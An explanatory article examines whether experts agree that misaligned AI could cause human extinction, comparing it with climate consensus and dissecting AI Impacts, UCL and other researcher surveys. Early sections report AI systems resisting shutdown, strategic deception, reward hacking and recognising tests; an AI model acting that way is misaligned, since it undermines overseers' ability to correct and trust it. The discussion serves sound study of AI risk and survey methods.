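# Is there an expert consensus that misaligned AI could cause human extinction? A comparison with climate change

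## What the claim of consensus means

Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Some researchers argue that a misaligned system, once capable enough, could escape human control and cause human extinction. AI experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with personal estimates ranging from roughly zero to above 99%. Yet in public debate, people who make this argument often claim that experts agree on it, much as climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet.

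The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended aims, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios noted that people inside AI labs can use such a number as shorthand for great uncertainty, while people outside increasingly heard it as a safety alarm.

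### Misaligned AI and loss of control

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on some measure. This can cause misalignment in two ways. The measure may differ from what the developers want, as when human raters reward answers that sound right and the system gets better at sounding right. Or the measure may match what the developers want, but the system learns a wrong general rule from its training examples, and the error shows only when conditions change.

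A misaligned chatbot may be no more than a nuisance. The worry about extinction concerns systems that can plan over long periods and act in the world. Extra resources and continued operation help with almost any aim, so a system could come to resist shutdown without being hostile to people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat this as a conditional argument. Whether a system behaves this way depends on its design and constraints, so the argument does not show that every capable AI must seek power.

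Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. It can be active, when systems undermine the measures that restrain them, or passive, when people hand over decisions until they cannot take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both. The "consensus" in its title is about what to research and does not imply agreement on how likely disaster is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety lab Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition of loss of control and found none. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open the possibility of regaining control, while several other documents describe loss of control as having no clear way back. The scale proposed by Stix and colleagues runs from small, easily contained deviations, through great damage that people can still contain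 at a cost, to human extinction. Two experts who both call loss of control likely may therefore have very different events in mind.

Tests of existing models do not settle the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews these tests and judges loss of control "not implausible". It finds emerging support for two of the relevant behaviours, strategic deception and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting a loophole). It describes results on situational awareness, such as a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as highly contested. It attributes the weakness of the evidence to immature testing and warns against reading that weakness as a sign of low risk.

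### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

Extinction means the death of all humans. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good, which Sienicki and Sienicki point out could happen amid material prosperity. "Catastrophe" is a broader term and often refers to something less severe. A catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, if the survivors could rebuild and govern themselves. "Existential risk" covers extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

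Of these outcomes, extinction carries the heaviest burden of proof, because people live in scattered places under very different conditions, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone arguing for extinction has to explain how an AI system would cause serious harm, how that harm would spread worldwide, why nobody would manage to stop it, and why no group of survivors would recover. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that each step needs its own support.

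The term "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's own probability that AI ends in disaster, blurs these distinctions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. One person's probabilities for different outcomes can differ widely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave two figures in 2023 that appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the probability that humanity has irreversibly "messed up" its future in the same period at 46%. Extinction requires that most humans die, so his probability of extinction in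 that period cannot exceed 20%, and quoting the 46% as his odds of extinction would more than double it.

### Four propositions under one word

Even where everyone means extinction, people use "consensus" for at least four propositions:

- Extinction from AI is possible.
- Its probability is too high to ignore.
- It is likely unless something changes.
- Reducing the risk should be a global priority.

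The claim that extinction is possible is the easiest of these to accept, since it doesn't commit a person to any number. The claim that the probability is too high to ignore requires at least a rough estimate, and a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save over eight million lives in expectation, because the whole world population is at stake. By this reasoning, even a small probability justifies a good deal of effort. Gowers takes the danger seriously, but he doesn't call extinction likely or argue for any particular position on the risk. He says he is no expert and had until recently worried more about climate change, but he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because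 he did not know how worried he ought to be.

The claim that extinction is likely unless something changes is far stronger, and it is conditional. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without more robust alignment. If that happens, he added in a line that Axios quoted, "most people could die". He made a conditional forecast of losing control and said that mass death could follow, but he did not forecast extinction.

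People can support making AI risk a global priority for reasons that have little to do with extinction. In 2023, for example, the security expert Bruce Schneier signed a one-sentence statement, coordinated by the Center for AI Safety, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison with other serious dangers, and admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, questioned the priority itself, asking whether the threat was as pressing as the pandemic then under way, the war in Ukraine or climate change. Someone who shares their doubt can still believe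 that AI might one day cause extinction.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the same kind of mixture in a survey of 111 AI experts. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. These answers are consistent, because a person can think the risks are overstated and still want researchers to be concerned about them.

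### A median is not an agreement

Consensus, in the sense that fits climate science, is near-unanimous agreement among the relevant experts on one stated proposition. An average is something else. Take an invented panel of 100 experts who each give a probability that AI will cause human extinction, and beside it a second panel whose members all give the same answer:

| Answer | Divided panel | Unanimous panel |
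|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 people | none |
| 1% | 19 people | none |
| 5% | 6 people | 100 people |
| 10% | 25 people | none |
| 50% | 20 people | none |
| **Median** | 5% | 5% |
| **Mean** | about 13% | 5% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. In the divided panel, the 50th and 51st answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%, although only six people hold that view. Thirty think extinction will not happen, and twenty put its probability at 50%. The unanimous panel also has a median of 5%, so the headline "experts put the risk at 5%" would fit either panel, even though only the unanimous one has a consensus.

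The mean, the sum of the answers divided by their number, also misleads, because a minority of high answers can raise it sharply. The twenty people who say 50% supply more than three-quarters of the divided panel's 13%. If they all moved to 90%, the mean would rise to about 21% and the median would not change. The median is sensitive to other small changes because so few people give answers near the middle. If two of the six people who say 5% changed their answer to 1%, the median would fall from 5% to 1%.

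The real figure behind many headlines is also a median of 5%, from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among machine-learning researchers. The figure covers both extinction and similar outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes "the median view" across thousands of researchers as at least a 5% chance. That is a fair description of the middle answer, but it is misleading if a reader takes it to mean that thousands of researchers share that view.

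Another objection is that the answers themselves are guesses. Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that nobody has data from which to calculate such a probability, and that combining hunches only produces another hunch. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose estimates journalists quote most often, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just making a wild guess", in remarks that Axios repeated. His own published figures include both 10–20% and more than 50%. The answers do record how worried informed people are, but the objection is a reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the risk. Even if every expert answered 5%, the figure would still be a guess unless they had good grounds for it.

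### Who counts as an expert

Surveys of expert opinion usually poll machine-learning researchers, who design and train AI systems, because they know the technology and are easy to find through their conference papers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability of doom above 99%, rejects them as authorities on this question. His paper *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that most of them specialize in some branch of AI and that knowing how to build systems doesn't mean knowing how to make them safe, just as a software developer is not necessarily a security expert. Safety researchers have studied the arguments more closely, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried about the danger, so polling only them would largely predetermine the result.

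Field's survey gives an idea of how much the choice matters. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap is wide, though the safety researchers' average is rough because they made up only about 9% of the sample and most came through a single fellowship programme. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek out the arguments, and a single survey cannot show which is true.

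Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions in scored tournaments, offer a different kind of expertise. They have shown skill at putting numbers on uncertain events, though mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 AI risk specialists, acknowledges that its panel lacked such a record and might give less reliable probabilities. It surveyed specialists instead because the task was to compare 24 kinds of risk in technical detail. It also cautions that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

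Social scientists can also claim relevant expertise, because whether a dangerous system gets the chance to do harm depends on how companies, governments and armies behave, and engineers have no special knowledge of that. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went further in 2021. He wrote in *AI Timelines* that there is no established field of experts on when AI will transform the world, and that relying on AI developers to answer such questions would be like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. He conceded that his own claims lacked the robust expert consensus that supports action on climate, but argued that waiting for one could waste years when preparation would matter.

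### What the strongest advocates concede

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold one of the most extreme positions in the debate, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, indicates. They do not claim that an expert consensus supports them. A page on the book's website, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, discusses a "lack of scientific consensus" and names the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as dissenters. Three scientists shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. The page describes two of them, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as outspoken about the danger and the third, LeCun, as dismissive.

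The page then argues that the disagreement is itself cause for alarm, because experts in a mature field would not differ this much about how their machines work, and AI companies are building ever more powerful systems anyway. The argument has some force, since a split among experts is not evidence of safety and a risk can be real before a field agrees on it. But if AI research is still at the stage of alchemy, as the page suggests, a confident forecast of doom is as poorly founded as a confident dismissal.

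In October 2025, the news site The Conversation asked five academics at Australian institutions whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). Five people chosen by an editor cannot represent a profession, so their reasons are more useful than the count. Aaron Snoswell and Simon Coghlan both answered no because of the limits of current systems, though each allowed that a future breakthrough might change their assessment. Sarah Bentley, the third, said any threat comes from the people who build and use AI. Niusha Shafiabady answered yes, citing both large-scale misuse and the erosion of human control. Seyedali Mirjalili also answered yes, but in his full reply he was more worried that humans would use AI to destroy civilisation, through militarisation and surveillance, than that AI would take over by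 itself. On extinction from misaligned AI in particular, his view is closer to that of the three who said no than to that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

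## Surveys that ask AI researchers how likely extinction is

The 5% median in the headlines comes from a survey that Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition is the newest with published results, and it is the one people usually mean when they cite "the survey of AI researchers". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

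### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace's team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people at those working addresses, 2,778 (15%) had answered at least one question by the time the survey closed on 24 October 2023.

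In a pilot, the team offered one small group $50, or an equal donation to charity, to complete a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, and offered another group nothing. The group offered payment replied at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. However, it included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier editions, so recipients could have worked out more.

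The full list of questions was too long for any one person, so software gave each respondent a random selection. Everyone got a broad question about the long-run effects of advanced AI and, towards the end, one of three versions of a question about extinction. About half got the first version, and about a quarter got each of the others. Because the software assigned the versions at random, a clear difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording.

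### The wording and the answers

All three versions of the question concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first is about the probability of "future AI advances causing" this outcome, with no time limit. The second is about the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. The third is the first with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

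The broad question rested on an assumption. Respondents had to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report these results:

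| Subject of the question | People who answered | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

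The means are higher than the medians. For the first version, the mean among the AI researchers was 16.2%, more than three times the median, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused that version for an audience at Harvard. The mean for the broad question was 9%.

None of the four questions asks about extinction alone. Three combine it with permanent disempowerment, and the fourth mentions it only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Grace acknowledges in the AI Impacts FAQ that the answers don't show how much probability respondents put on literal extinction. She adds that there is some evidence the share is low, since several people wrote in about other outcomes. Most of the questions also don't single out misaligned AI. The first, for example, would cover extinction in a war fought with AI weapons that people fully controlled.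 Only the second, about control, comes close to the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

That second version also has the highest median, which is odd because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. The second version therefore can't be more probable than the first. No individual respondent made this mistake, because each saw only one version. Naming a cause probably makes an event easier to imagine, which would explain the higher estimates. In an experiment from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman, and most subjects judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. Some respondents may also have misread the wording about control, taking the loss of control as given and estimating only how likely disaster would be after that.

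The gap in answers is smaller than the gap in medians. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median jumps from one round number to the next. The share of respondents who answered 10% or higher rose only from 47% to 51%, but that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Chance alone could produce a four-point difference between random groups of this size. The control version also had a median of 10% in 2022, which is some evidence against this being chance, though only 162 people answered it then.

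### Hope and worry in the same people

On the broad question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 58% of all respondents, including 48% of these optimists, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

Grace's team also asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals were "not set right" came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by how many people said they deserved extreme concern.

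The team also listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043 and asked how likely each was. Seeking power was the only one the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Grace and colleagues note that this trait is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction, and that respondents disagreed about it.

A majority (54%) nevertheless agreed that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had identified a very important problem, or one of the most important in the field, when he warned that a highly capable system may follow its instructions to the letter and still miss what people meant. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. On another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. A campaigner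 could cite either result as the view of the profession.

### From 2016 to 2023

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

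In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which included the launch of ChatGPT, respondents became less inclined to predict extremely good or extremely bad outcomes. The share who put 10% or more on an extremely bad outcome dropped from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. Meanwhile, the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. Some of any change between the surveys could come from the sample, since the team invited authors from two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. But the 2023 respondents who had published in the original two venues held much the same opinions as the other respondents.

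One survey outside the series found a median below the steady 5%. In 2019 another team, led by Baobao Zhang, put a similar list of outcomes to researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, and 524 of the 2,652 they invited took part. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. In a 2022 survey, researchers in computational linguistics said whether they agreed with a statement instead of estimating a probability. Of these, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

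### Objections to the questions

When the 2023 results came out as a preprint in January 2024, some AI researchers thought the organisers had biased the survey towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist, because some researchers don't expect anyone to build it. He argued that almost any result based on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion.

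The objection is fair for the broad question, but it can't explain the overall result. The three extinction versions contain no such assumption, and somewhat larger shares of respondents answered 10% or more on those than on the broad question. Grace also points out that half the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before reading any mention of extinction. She defended the choice of subject to Scientific American, saying that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

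Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He complained that the questions speculate about extinction without naming a mechanism. The critics have the stronger argument here, because a respondent who pictures an engineered virus and another who pictures a machine takeover can both write 5%. The combined result is therefore little evidence about either danger. Even the version of the question about control does not specify how losing control would lead to mass death.

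Critics also raised concerns about funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and AI Impacts has received grants from backers of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources. Many of its members rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Grace answers that funding for such work is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any one donor, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. The team also registered its analysis plan in advance and released the anonymised data, so sceptics can check the calculations, though a different team might still have chosen different questions.

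### Who answered, and who did not

About 85% of the invited researchers did not take part. If their opinions differ from those of the researchers who did, the results suffer from non-response bias. In particular, people worried about AI may have been more willing to reply.

Grace's first defence is that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey like hers. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and notes that a larger University College London survey of AI researchers got 4%. This defence is weak because a low response rate can distort results even if it is common. When AI Impacts posted a summary of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that leading medical journals want survey response rates above 60%, and proposed inviting fewer people and paying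 them $100 each. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had answered.

Her evidence from inside the survey is stronger. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. If the questions about extinction had put sceptics off, many people would have quit on reaching them. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third.

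The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She guessed that the replies would come mostly from junior people. Highly cited respondents gave similar answers to respondents overall, though. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations. The share was lower, 48%, among people who had spent at least twenty years in their field.

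Mitchell also criticises the choice of whom to invite. The six venues do not include FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on the ethics of AI, and Grace's team did not add them when it broadened the survey after 2022. The choice of venues could also skew the sample towards enthusiasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

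Another commenter on the forum estimated how much this could change the results. If people who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to take part as everyone else, and made up 40% of respondents, their true share would be only about 20%. The commenter thought a threefold difference was implausible, given such a vague invitation, and that a factor of about 1.5, similar to the demographic gaps, was more realistic. The true share would then be about 30%.

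Self-selection could change the widely reported median of 5% much more easily than the finding that a sizeable minority of AI researchers sees a serious risk. On the broad question, 58% of respondents answered 5% or more and 42% answered less. If the first group were only about 1.4 times as likely to take part as the second, the whole profession would be evenly split, and any stronger bias would mean the true median was below 5%. Even a threefold difference in participation, however, would leave roughly a fifth of AI researchers giving a probability of 10% or more.

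A sample made up mainly of worried volunteers would give quite different answers. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the existential risk from AI, and its median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

### What an answer of 5% means

Few people have practice estimating the chance of rare events, so respondents may have written 5% when they believed the chance was closer to one in a million. A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues offers some evidence for this. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the researchers showed them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

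Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is tiny and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She adds that many respondents wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they too had meant minuscule numbers. She also notes that the lightning effect has appeared only once, among people without technical training. Her reply counts against the idea that people who write 5% mean something like 0.0001%. It is weaker against a milder suggestion from the forum discussion, that many people write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". The median did not change from 2016 to 2023, which fits that reading as well as a stable belief.

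Grace takes comfort from the similar results across her four questions. Elsewhere in the survey, though, wording changed the same population's forecasts by decades. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at all *tasks* by 2047, but at all *occupations* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The agreement among the extinction questions is reassuring by comparison, but those questions are very similar, and none of them changed the format of the answer as Karger and colleagues did.

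The team at University College London objects to surveys that ask researchers for predictions, such as the probability of a catastrophe, because it thinks they hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. Its own survey asked about attitudes instead. The criticism applies more to the headlines than to the paper, in which Grace and colleagues plot hundreds of individual answers and stress how widely they differ. But the surveys do hide some uncertainty, because a single probability does not show how firmly someone holds it. A researcher who carefully worked out an estimate of 5% looks the same as one who guessed 5%.

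Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. The first is that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey disproved that. The second is that governments have to act on some guess about the future, so they may as well know what informed people guess.

### The respondents who had barely thought about it

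One finding supports both Grace and her critics. Her team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines before the survey. The possible answers included "very little" (for example, they couldn't remember thinking about it) and "a little" (for example, it had come up in conversation a few times). Among those who chose either of these answers, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

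Grace considers this the best evidence that the result was not caused by worried researchers being more likely to reply. Someone who has barely thought about a danger is unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to publicise it. Excluding everyone with even a moderate interest in the subject does not change the median. The test includes only people who replied, so it cannot detect every kind of bias. It still misses researchers who deleted the email because they think such forecasts are worthless.

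The same result makes the figure less impressive as expert judgement. The respondents know how to build AI systems, but by their own account they had given almost no thought to the risk they were estimating, so their 5% is a first reaction. Only about one in ten reported having given the subject "a great deal" of thought. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a higher median, 9%, though, as with Field's survey, it is unclear whether the thinking or the worry came first. The survey therefore largely measures how AI researchers respond when someone raises the question. It is useful to know that they did not dismiss it, but their answers are not the findings of a profession that has studied the subject.

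### Common misreadings

The 5% is a probability, so it is wrong to say that 5% of AI researchers expect extinction. A researcher who answers 5% thinks there is a 95% chance that neither extinction nor permanent disempowerment will happen.

The survey's 5% figure was the median answer to a question about human extinction or disempowerment. Newspaper headlines in January 2024 left out disempowerment and wrongly reported the figure as researchers' shared view of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Across all three versions of the questions about extinction, 2,637 people answered, or 95% of respondents. Critics who say that only a handful answered are looking at one version at a time.

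Advocates sometimes use the other figures as evidence of agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat. Its evidence includes the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The paper quotes the figure correctly, but the other 62% gave a lower probability, and the question did not mention misalignment. Respondents came closest to agreement on policy, where 70% favoured giving safety research a higher priority.

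### The age of the answers

The survey was published in a journal in October 2025, but all these answers date from October 2023, before the advances of 2025 and 2026. Grace's team ran the next edition in 2024, and in October 2025 she described its results as "coming soon". In May 2026 the archive of the AI Impacts blog still had no results from it and no posts newer than her October one. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the first extinction question to 241 AI models and still used the 1,321 answers from 2023 to represent AI researchers.

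Opinion may well have shifted since then. In 2023, Grace's team asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster progress, and the rest chose the current pace. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys used different questions, so their figures cannot measure how far views have shifted, and support for a slowdown is not an estimate of the probability of extinction.

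## Surveys that ask AI researchers what worries them and what they support

Some surveys ask AI researchers about their worries and opinions instead of asking for probabilities. The largest comes from a team at University College London (UCL), which analysed replies from more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, take this as a sign that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. UCL's 3% measures something different from AI Impacts' 5% median, although people can cite the two figures on opposite sides of the argument over whether experts fear extinction. The 3% is the share of researchers who worry most about existential risk, while the 5% is the median of the probabilities researchers gave.

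### Whom the London team asked

No ready-made list of AI researchers existed, so O'Donovan's team built one from an online repository of preprints (papers posted before peer review). The team collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four fields: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

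Of the people invited, 7,595 started the UCL survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 of the replies. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Grace compares her own 15% response rate with a figure of about 4% for the UCL survey, which counts only the analysed replies. This is a little unfair, because her 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question. On the same basis, the UCL figure would be closer to 7.6%, about half of hers. About 30% of those who started the UCL survey did not finish it, compared with about 5% in Grace's survey.

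In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace also objects that the choice of whom to survey was not transparent and that a fifth of the completed surveys were apparently left out. She was writing before the 2026 paper, which answers the first point by listing the fields and dates. On the second, the paper says the team kept only people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. If that accounts for all the missing replies, more than a thousand people filled in the whole questionnaire without giving consent, which is surprisingly many. Grace's most serious criticism still applies, because the paper reports no attempt to measure how the people who replied differ from those who didn't. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

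The UCL sample is also broader than Grace's. She invited authors from six leading AI venues, whereas the preprint list included scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. Three-quarters of the UCL respondents said their job "mostly" involved AI. They lived in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%), but the survey was available only in English. Most (77%) worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government, so the survey is better evidence of academic opinion than of opinion inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

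### Sorting 3,718 answers

The 3% comes from an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents could write whatever they liked, and 3,718 of them wrote something. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher went through a tenth of the answers and came up with 65 categories, or codes. After discussing these, the team settled on 51 codes and applied them to all the answers, giving some answers two or three codes. For this reason the shares add up to well over 100%. The table gives a selection from O'Donovan and colleagues:

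| Code | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | Lost work and fewer openings | 7.1% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control | 4.0% |
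| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, says that "subjective judgment shaped the codes and categories", but argues that people who knew the debate could notice distinctions that software would miss. The paper reports no test in which a second person independently coded the same answers, the usual way to find out how much the results depend on the coder.

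Some of the published answers were hard to categorize. The team filed an answer about a powerful tool falling into "the wrong hands" under misuse, although the phrase suggests someone with bad intentions. It filed a fear that AI's carbon footprint could worsen global warming "to the point society fails" under environment, although that outcome would be a catastrophe. Another respondent wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". The team filed this under safety, but a different coder might have counted it as existential risk.

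Karanam also found that few respondents who wrote about misuse described a particular case. Someone who wrote "misuse" may have meant students cheating in exams or terrorists designing a virus. The code could therefore include some fears of mass death, but these would be about how people use AI, not about misaligned systems.

### How much the separate codes matter

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a danger that begins with misalignment and loss of control and ends with extinction. A respondent worried about that sequence could have written about any part of it, and the team coded the cause and the outcome separately. The team would probably have coded an answer like "we won't be able to control it" under alignment and control, outside the 3%.

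The published figures imply that between 4.0% and 7.4% of the answers were coded under existential risk, under alignment and control, or under both. The share is 4.0% if every answer coded under existential risk also received the code for alignment and control, and 7.4% if no answer received both. Adding the codes for advanced AI, safety and disempowerment raises the maximum to 12.0%, slightly more than the share for malicious use, the largest single code.

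That maximum overstates fear of extinction. The paper's example of a worry about alignment is that important decisions will be made with AI that may not share human interests, which could mean anything from unfair loans to a war. Even the code for existential risk covers any "catastrophic or irreversible harm". Some of the 3.4% may not have been thinking of extinction, and some other respondents probably were. Merging the codes for AI takeover while leaving the others separate would also be inconsistent. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together account for nearly 25% of the answers, about twice the highest total for worries about advanced AI.

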